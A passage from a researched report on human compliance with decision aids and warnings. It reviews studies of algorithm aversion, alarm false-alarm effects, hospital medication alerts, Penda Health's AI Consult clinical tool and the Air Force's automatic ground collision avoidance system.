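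In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed dangers should reduce reliance. The evidence for this separation is mixed. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment with 88 people who monitored a signaling system during a flight task, the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that when people thought the risk was high, a system prone to false alarms led them to double-check more often after silences as well as after alarms. Too many false alarms may therefore also make people doubt the system when it is silent.

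A few misses can sharply reduce people's reliance on an alarm. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants could look up data showing whether a container was really bad. They almost never looked when the alarm's silence was right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of the silences when it was right 93% of the time.

This complicates the case for the selective alert, which misses 30 of every 100 harmful cases instead of 10. Because harm is so rare, 99.7% of the cases it doesn't flag are still harmless, and users may hardly notice the misses. If they used to find some of the missed cases themselves and now stop looking, the selective alert could lose much of its advantage.

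### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People sometimes abandon an aid that performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict from application files how well business students had done, and gave the same task to a statistical model. Each participant saw the model's results, their own, both or neither, then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus. The model's predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average and the participants' by about 27, but people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

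The effect held in a larger study, where 1,036 people ranked US states by airline passengers and the model's average error was about half of theirs. It also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Across five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human forecasts saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence more readily in a model than in a person after seeing errors. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing people's larger errors lowered confidence in people in only one.

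*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports what looks like the opposite result. The team asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them that either an algorithm or other people had estimated it at 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from people. Participants also relied more on algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. When the team described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, the researchers predicted that people would favor human advice.

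The two sets of results are compatible because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. People in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model make mistakes also tended to prefer it or had no clear preference. The alternative also matters. In another of Logg's experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over a stranger's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Training does not always lead people to give algorithmic advice less weight. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public both failed to follow correct AI advice about 45% of the time. That experiment did not test whether they would have followed a human adviser more often.

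Later reviews suggest that neither preference is general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the setting and how researchers measured it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another meta-analysis, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't feel that the decision needs to be personalized. If so, a patient might welcome an algorithm that reads a scan but object to one that chooses the treatment.

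People can be more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, offered 288 participants a model that predicted students' mathematics scores. Only 32% chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In a later study with 816 people, allowing adjustments of just two points raised use from 47% to 68%. Accuracy also improved, because more people used the model, which was more accurate than they were, and most changed its forecasts by less than the limit.

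The effect of giving people control over a model depends on the type of control. In a study of 1,040 people, those who could completely overrule 10 of 20 forecasts chose the model 77% of the time, up from 47%, but were no more accurate than people who had no control. They made large changes, and those who rejected the model made especially poor forecasts. Many safety measures, such as a block on a prescription, give a yes-or-no answer that leaves no room for a small adjustment. Giving people control over such a measure usually means letting them overrule it, which may raise recorded use without preventing more harm.

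### Advice from language models

People may trust chatbots too readily until they see evidence of mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%.

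Trust started high and fell when participants saw evidence of error, much as it did for the statistical models. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, about what they would have got by guessing, so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice themselves. A specialist using a chatbot in a familiar field might do better.

Seeing an AI tool make mistakes also reduces what people will pay to use it, though not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans a tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept the same success rate when participants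 used it, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one mistake and 25 after five. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability. But it suggests that people undervalued the tool most when it was accurate, and that a large gain in accuracy made them only modestly more willing to use it. Mistakes on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

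Explanations may make people use a decision aid more without improving their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. When they saw only its recommendation, they correctly followed or rejected it in 61.8% of cases. With more detailed advice and explanations, this rose to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI. The increase came from following the AI more often, and participants became no better at telling good advice from bad.

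### Effort, workload and repetition

People can trust an alert and still not have time for it. Suppose each alert takes a minute to deal with and staff can spare three hours for every 10,000 cases. They could answer all 169 selective alerts and catch 70 harmful cases, but they could answer only 180 of the 1,080 sensitive alerts and would catch about 15 harmful cases.

Drawing on interviews with employees about security rules, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham argued in 2008 that people have a "compliance budget", a limit on the effort they will put into rules that bring them no personal benefit. Once they reach that limit, they skip further rules or find ways around them, even if each new rule is reasonable on its own. Whether people use one measure therefore depends partly on how many others they already face. The interviews are good evidence that employees think this way, but they can't establish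 how large the budget is or whether compliance falls gradually or all at once.

Research can easily miss the burden of complying with a warning. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, calls this burden one of the few well-established influences on whether warnings work, and notes that people who merely tell a researcher they would obey don't bear it.

In later experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check whether an alarm was true, but each check took about eight seconds away from filling orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But when half the alarms or fewer were true, they filled only about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

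Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference to another 60 students. Adding a third task had a much larger effect. Among 60 students with this heavier workload, those with the least reliable alarm went back to ignoring most of its warnings. A quick way to verify an alarm may therefore do little for people who are already too busy. All these participants were students earning small bonuses for short sessions, and staff on a long shift might give up checking sooner.

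Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps repeating. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can happen even when every alarm is correct. Someone who sees the same justified confirmation box fifty times a day may click "yes" before reading it. In the first chemical-plant experiment, participants with mostly true alarms still answered nearly all of them in the second half, so repetition alone had not weakened their response. But the two halves together lasted only 26 minutes, and participants lost points for each mistake. Months of identical prompts could have a different effect, and people who supervise coding agents may become less careful within a single session.

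A designer can separate the two causes by checking whether responses also decline when the prompts are nearly always right. If responses do decline, the remedy is to show fewer prompts or vary them, since making them more accurate would not help.

### Responsibility for the outcome

People who must answer for a decision may not want to leave it to a machine. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that they feel a need to contribute, and that just approving the AI's answer feels wrong to them even when it would give the best results. The article links this to findings from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, where people helped by a more accurate AI often do worse than the AI alone. Those findings also fit simpler explanations, such as mistrust or difficulty in spotting the AI's mistakes. To isolate the effect of responsibility,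 an experiment would have to vary only who takes the blame.

Fear of blame could also make people more likely to obey a decision aid. A doctor who overrides a warning leaves a record, which looks bad if the patient is then harmed. The students in the chemical-plant experiments also seemed to worry more about a miss than a false alarm. They checked alarms with a 10% chance of being true far more often than alarms with a 90% chance, although the penalties and the risk of error were the same. Fear of blame probably discourages whichever mistake is easier to trace to the person who made it.

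### Which causes would a perfect aid remove?

If an aid never made a mistake, the cry-wolf effect caused by false alarms and the aversion that follows visible errors should both fade. Designers who can't eliminate mistakes will usually gain more by reducing false alarms than by reducing misses, at least when harm is rare. The selective alert also saves effort by interrupting people 84% less often than the sensitive one.

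Some users will never discover that an aid is accurate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people see how a case turns out only if they act on it, as when a doctor can learn whether a growth is cancerous only by taking a biopsy. A doctor who dismisses a warning gets no evidence about whether it was right, so may keep overruling an accurate aid indefinitely, even while reasoning correctly from the cases that do provide evidence. Publishing the aid's accuracy may not be enough, since, according to In-Mind, people act as if AI were less reliable than the figures they have been shown.

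Other causes have little to do with the aid's accuracy. Even an accurate prompt takes time to read, people may stop reading one they have seen many times, and the person in charge may want to make the decision. A user may also have different goals from the designer. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box for each order. Workers sometimes packed an order into a smaller box because they knew the items would fold or compress, which the algorithm did not account for. Better data could fix that. Workers also chose larger boxes than recommended, possibly because these were easier to pack. If so, a more accurate recommendation would not change their minds, but a smaller box that was just as easy to pack might.

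## What happened when hospitals put decision aids to use?

Much of the evidence on how people treat warnings at work comes from software that checks prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record and may show an alert, for example if the record lists an allergy. The doctor can usually override the alert by choosing a reason from a list, which makes overrides easy to count.

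### Medication alerts

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined drug-allergy alerts at a 1,306-bed hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts they received in 2023. That rate is above the range of 44% to 97% reported for such alerts in a review the paper cites.

Most of the alerts were probably needless. Only one in ten was for the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. The 52% is better evidence of false alarms, because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction.

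However, prescribers don't seem to have been checking for this. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had taken the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of that. They overrode 98.5% even when the listed reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them.

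Reviewers have to check patients' records to find out how many overrides are clinically appropriate. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Prescribers overrode 53% of the alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. These figures imply that prescribers wrongly overrode about 6% of all allergy alerts and 69% of all kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss this difference.

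In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides made up less than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the injuries. Some of the difference in injury rates may exist because doctors make more mistakes with patients who are already at high risk. Still, a hospital would do better to look for the dangerous overrides than to try to reduce the total.

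### The same alert in different departments

Override rates for a single alert can also vary widely between departments. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examines a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of ibuprofen and similar painkillers. This slower breakdown may raise the risk of side effects such as bleeding. Clinicians at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 4% in emergency departments, 14% on inpatient wards, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology.

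Much of this spread probably comes from differences in patients' prescription histories. Clinicians accepted 96% of alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these drugs, but only 25% for patients who had received one in roughly the past year. A rheumatologist may know that a patient has taken the drug for years without trouble, which an emergency doctor meeting a new patient wouldn't know. But earlier prescriptions can't explain all of the spread, because primary care departments still had 2.7 times the odds of an override after Massmann and colleagues adjusted for them.

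High acceptance doesn't prove that the alert improved treatment, either. About 86% of these alerts were for patients who break the drugs down at an intermediate rate. The guideline generally recommends a lower dose for them, but clinicians changed the dose in under 3% of all responses. The most common response, at 43%, was to drop the drug and order nothing in its place. The alert removed the drug unless the clinician chose to keep it, so accepting the alert took little effort. Some patients whose drug was dropped may not have needed a painkiller, but others may have gone without one they needed.

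### Overriding an alert and then taking its advice

Doctors sometimes override an alert and later do what it recommended. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analyzed a trial at 15 American primary care clinics, where an alert recommended blood-pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor couldn't continue without responding. Doctors overrode it 60% of the time and put it off until the next visit 15% of the time.

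The trial randomly assigned doctors to see the alert or not. In the alert group, 49.9% of patients received the recommended kind of care, compared with 34.6% in the other group, and blood pressure improved more. Yet the alert did badly when judged by how often doctors overrode it. It appeared before the visit had properly begun, and one doctor asked, in capitals, to get rid of an alert "that stops me from starting a visit". The most common reason for overriding was that the doctor would measure the patient's blood pressure again, followed by plans to review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which are sensible steps before prescribing.

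Forcing doctors to respond to the alert also had a downside, because in four cases they appear to have signed a prescription from within it by mistake. One patient noticed an unfamiliar drug in a visit summary and wrote to ask about it.

The override rate was a poor measure of this alert's benefit because it counted only what doctors did in the pop-up. To find out whether an alert changes care, researchers need to know what doctors would have done without it. Researchers in this trial knew that because the software also ran silently for doctors in the comparison group.

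### Bar codes on doorjambs

Unlike an override, which leaves a record, a workaround can look like perfect compliance. The classic account is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* by Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), who studied five American hospitals by shadowing nurses, interviewing staff and analyzing computer logs. Before giving a drug, a nurse is supposed to scan the bar codes on the patient's wristband and on the drug, so the computer can check that the patient should get that drug, at that dose and time.

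Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses kept copies of patients' bar codes on carts, on doorjambs or on rings attached to their belts, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them all on one cart. In each case the computer confirmed a match, but nobody had checked that the right patient was in the bed, so the system could miss the patient mix-ups it was meant to catch.

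The researchers also listed 31 causes of the workarounds. Wristbands got wet or went missing, and patients chewed them. Drug labels were torn or smudged, some drugs had no bar code, scanners broke, batteries ran down and the wireless connection dropped. When a wristband is unreadable and the patient is in pain, the nurse has to choose between following the procedure and giving the drug on time. Nurses also openly overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. Those figures do not include the copied bar codes, and finding workarounds of that kind requires direct observation on the ward.

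These causes suggest that a mandate is not enough, because the hospitals already required nurses to scan. A stricter rule would not have fixed the wristbands or the batteries, and it might have led nurses to make more copies.

### A sepsis warning that doctors answered

TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis used in five American hospitals between 2018 and 2020, is a well-known case of high engagement. It estimated each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and prompted a doctor or other senior clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. According to Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, the system flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

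Together, those last two figures mean that clinicians confirmed about a third of all alerts. Many of the alerts they dismissed were presumably false, so the confirmation rate doesn't show that they ignored two thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians answered nearly nine in ten alerts, which is a much better sign of use than a high confirmation rate would be, because a clinician who confirmed every alert would not be exercising any judgment.

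In a companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Adams, Henry and colleagues studied deaths among 6,877 sepsis patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

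This figure is an association and does not show that TREWS saved those lives. All 6,877 patients had an alert, and the study compared those whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians did not. Clinicians are more likely to confirm an alert quickly when the signs of sepsis are obvious, the ward is quiet or the doctor is especially attentive. Any of these could also lead to earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths without an alert. The adjustment covers what was in the patient's record, but not what the doctor saw at the bedside. The figure could also understate the system's benefit, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. To measure the system's effect, hospitals would have had to assign some wards or clinicians to work without it.

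The widely sold sepsis model discussed earlier fared worse. Staff could often mute its alerts without judging them, whereas TREWS prompted staff to judge each one. But the two systems also differed in accuracy and were used in different hospitals, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results was due to design.

### AI Consult, on request

The best-documented case involving a language model comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, a button in its electronic records. Clinical officers could click it to get advice on a patient's diagnosis and treatment from one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

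Use grew slowly. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of all 258,106 visits from February to September 2024. The monthly rate rose from 4% to 47%. Korom and colleagues put adoption of this version at about 60% of visits. They don't date that figure, which may come from later months or exclude visits, such as dental ones, where clinicians rarely used the tool.

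Interviews with staff help explain why clinicians didn't use the tool in some visits. Some saved it for difficult or unclear cases. One compared it to a calculator, which is slower than doing one plus one in your head. The internet connection was unreliable, and the tool sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Obong’o and colleagues concluded that wrongly confident clinicians will underuse a tool they must ask for help. Clinicians who have missed something usually don't know it, so they see no reason to consult the tool.

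Asking a decision aid for advice didn't always change what clinicians did. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked the tool for its most detailed advice. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of these visits, but the clinician changed nothing in 62%. In 362 visits, about a quarter, the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful guidance. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, so high ratings didn't mean that they acted on the advice.

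The physicians also judged that 115 responses, or 8%, contained harmful recommendations. Clinicians at least partly followed 58% of these, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice. At least part of this gap can be explained by mistakes that were already in the clinicians' notes. In many of the most serious cases, the tool had endorsed such a mistake, so the clinician could "follow" the advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice meant changing the plan. The review found no patients who came to harm as a result of the harmful recommendations.

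### The redesign

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for it. From January 2025, AI Consult checked the record whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up meant a serious problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could leave the plan unchanged.

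Much of the work went into timing. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Another version could set off a new alert each time a clinician acknowledged the last one. Red alerts about incomplete medical histories were individually reasonable, but there were so many that Penda relaxed the standard. In effect, it accepted somewhat weaker performance on tests in the hope of keeping clinicians' attention.

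Penda made a similar choice about the model. It used GPT-4o rather than slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models had advantages on difficult medical questions, but Penda judged that advice had to arrive before the clinician moved on. When use grew and responses slowed down, engineers rewrote the software to bring the average wait under three seconds. Penda thus chose a somewhat weaker model because clinicians were more likely to use it, which is the approach this report argues for. But it didn't compare the two kinds of model in its clinics, so we don't know whether a slower one would have prevented more errors.

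### Shadow mode and "left in red"

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, checking every visit and storing its verdicts but showing the clinician nothing. Penda could then see how often clinicians corrected a problem without a warning.

Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. A visit can end in red because the clinician never saw the alert, dismissed it without reading it, or read it and disagreed. The rate does not distinguish between these causes, but it gave managers a reason to investigate.

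Shadow mode made the rate much more informative because it also covered visits without the tool. Of those visits, 45 to 50% started with a red verdict and about 40% ended with one. Some problems therefore went away without an alert, perhaps because the clinician was still filling in the notes. If Penda had looked only at clinicians with the tool, it would have credited the alerts with those corrections too.

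In the first month, the alerts made almost no difference, and 35 to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found that most were sound, so they started a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool and coached others. Managers showed clinicians how often their own visits ended in red and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Clinicians who had been writing up visits afterwards learned to do it during the visit, because otherwise the advice came too late.

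| | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with the tool | 35–40% | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, without it | 35–40% | About 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts during the first month, so the study can't separate these effects. Not everyone responded. The left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero among the best-performing tenth of clinicians, while the worst-performing tenth slipped back towards the end.

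Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed level among those without it. Counting only heeded alerts would miss this benefit, because a clinician who has learned to avoid a mistake no longer triggers the alert.

### Fewer errors on paper

The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of these clinicians' visits, compared with 35% for clinicians without the tool, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

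The main reason for caution is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, where raters depend most on what the clinician wrote down. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Patients reported little difference. About a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda.

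The left-in-red rate has a related weakness, because the tool rates work that its own alerts have influenced. A clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. The colors only partly matched the physicians' ratings. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment and in 34% of those that ended in green.

Korom and colleagues judged two deaths during the study potentially preventable. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, where the tool had recorded several red alerts without showing them to the clinician. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen levels died in the study's first month. The tool had recommended oxygen, but alerts weren't displaying reliably then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

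### The randomized trial

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether better notes lead to better health. The trial took place at 16 Penda clinics and began four days after the earlier study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

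Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is compatible with both a substantial benefit and no benefit.

The raw figures lean slightly against the tool and the adjusted ones lean in its favor, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, a simple comparison of totals will mislead. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that depends on it this much is weak evidence of benefit.

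The trial was also too small to detect the improvement expected from the earlier study. If treatment failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors, the failure rate would drop from 2% to about 1.7%, or roughly 3 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is 10 fewer per 1,000. Their results rule out a benefit much larger than 13 fewer per 1,000, but the trial could easily have missed a small one.

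The comparison group may also have been unusually good. Its clinicians worked alongside colleagues who had AI Consult, and the tool had been available across the network the year before. If they had already learned from it, the trial would understate how much the tool could help in a clinic that had never had it.

### Sound alerts, half followed

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4% mostly safe and appropriate, about 92% in all. They rated 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

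Those figures imply that partial compliance was often unjustified. The panel found 716 responses unjustified, but only 427 alerts were followed completely or not at all. Even if all 427 of those responses were unjustified, at least 289 partial responses were too, which is half of all partial responses. A dashboard that counted partial compliance as success would have shown 77% adherence.

The trial introduced no incentives to use the tool because the researchers wanted to see what it did under routine conditions, so the result doesn't show whether better adherence would have prevented more treatment failures. It might have, but patients also fail to recover because of the illness itself or because they can't afford the medicine, and alerts can do little about either problem.

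The notes improved again. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they rated the recorded treatment plan as appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics, but the numbers were small. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, and running the model cost about 4 cents.

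Penda's experience supports part of the thesis. The redesign got the tool into every visit, and the measured benefit in 2025 became clear only once clinicians started acting on the alerts. The tool had to be used to help, but use alone was not enough. To prevent a treatment failure, a sound warning has to reach the clinician in time, the clinician has to act on all of it, and the action has to change the course of the illness. Penda made good progress on the first step and some on the second. The trial did not establish whether clinicians' actions changed the course of the illness.

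### When patients use the model themselves

Penda's clinicians knew which symptoms to record and could recognize bad advice at least some of the time. People without medical training have neither advantage. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

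When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the people without a model.

The experiment required these participants to use the tool, so low uptake can't explain the result. Information got lost in the conversation because people often left out symptoms the model needed, and they didn't always pick out the right condition when the model suggested it among others. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a developer who had tested the models without users would have seen a score of 95% and had no reason to suspect a problem.

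## What does military experience show about trusted and ignored systems?

The hospital systems left the decision with a clinician, who could ignore good advice. The US Air Force had the same difficulty with cockpit warnings, and eventually added the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls for a few seconds to stop pilots from flying an undamaged fighter into the ground. Pilots can do this when they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes caused 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

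### Six warning systems

Before Auto GCAS, engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance program at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. An unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning, and a disoriented one might respond wrongly.

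We can't tell from the unchanged accident rate whether annoyance or incapacity was the bigger problem. A better-timed warning might have been enough if it was annoyance, but only automatic recovery could help if it was incapacity. Warnings have done better elsewhere in aviation. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit terrain warnings with a significant reduction in such accidents, but think these warnings have reached the point of diminishing returns.

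### Taking over at the last moment

Auto GCAS locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation and compares its path with a digital map of the terrain. It reduces the ground ahead to a profile of the highest points. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately, rolling its wings level, pulling up at five times the force of gravity and climbing.

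A pilot can therefore dive straight at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as there is still room to pull out. The system acts only when the recovery path, with an allowance for error, is about to touch the terrain. It then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

The developers had pilots fly towards terrain at various angles and pull up at the limit of their comfort, to find out when they would consider a takeover premature. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Time turned out to be a better measure than height above the ground, which earlier designs had used, because a height that is ample in a shallow descent may be far too low in a steep, fast dive.

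Niedober and colleagues report that a takeover was acceptable if it came no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last point at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. Burns said the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. On these figures, a pilot in control would normally have pulled up at least 0.7 seconds earlier. A takeover is therefore a strong sign that something has gone wrong, unlike the hospital alerts that were mostly false alarms.

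### Why preventing collisions came third

Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority. The system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot's mission, and must prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, so the other two requirements take precedence when they conflict with it.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version, describes a system that switches itself off if a faulty sensor keeps it from confirming which way up the aircraft is, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. The system is also required not to act unless a collision is imminent. The page explains that pilots turn off systems that constantly interfere, and that unnecessary pull-ups could distract or disorient them.

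This ranking gives up some protection. When the system is off because its data is doubtful, a pilot might crash. Waiting until the last moment also leaves little room for errors in the map, navigation or predicted recovery, all of which had to fit within the 1.5 seconds. An earlier takeover would tolerate larger errors but would interrupt low flying and attack runs that the pilot had under control.

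The sacrifice appears to have been small. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that Auto GCAS was designed to prevent up to 98% of historical accidents. Pilots can switch it off, so a system that prevented every accident while on would still protect them less if it were on during fewer than 98% as many dangerous moments as Auto GCAS. Given how pilots had treated the earlier warnings, the designers made a good trade. But 98% is a design target, and it doesn't show how much of the remaining 2% is due to the ranking.

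The trade-off between protection and nuisance activations is harder in civilian aircraft. A light aircraft can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so its system has to start the recovery sooner, when the pilot may still have things under control. One remedy, which can raise use without weakening the safety measure, is to let the system choose among a straight climb and climbing turns to the left or right. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) draws on 53 test flights in a light aircraft. Its early data suggest that, with several escape routes available, much gentler maneuvers can protect the aircraft without causing many nuisance activations.

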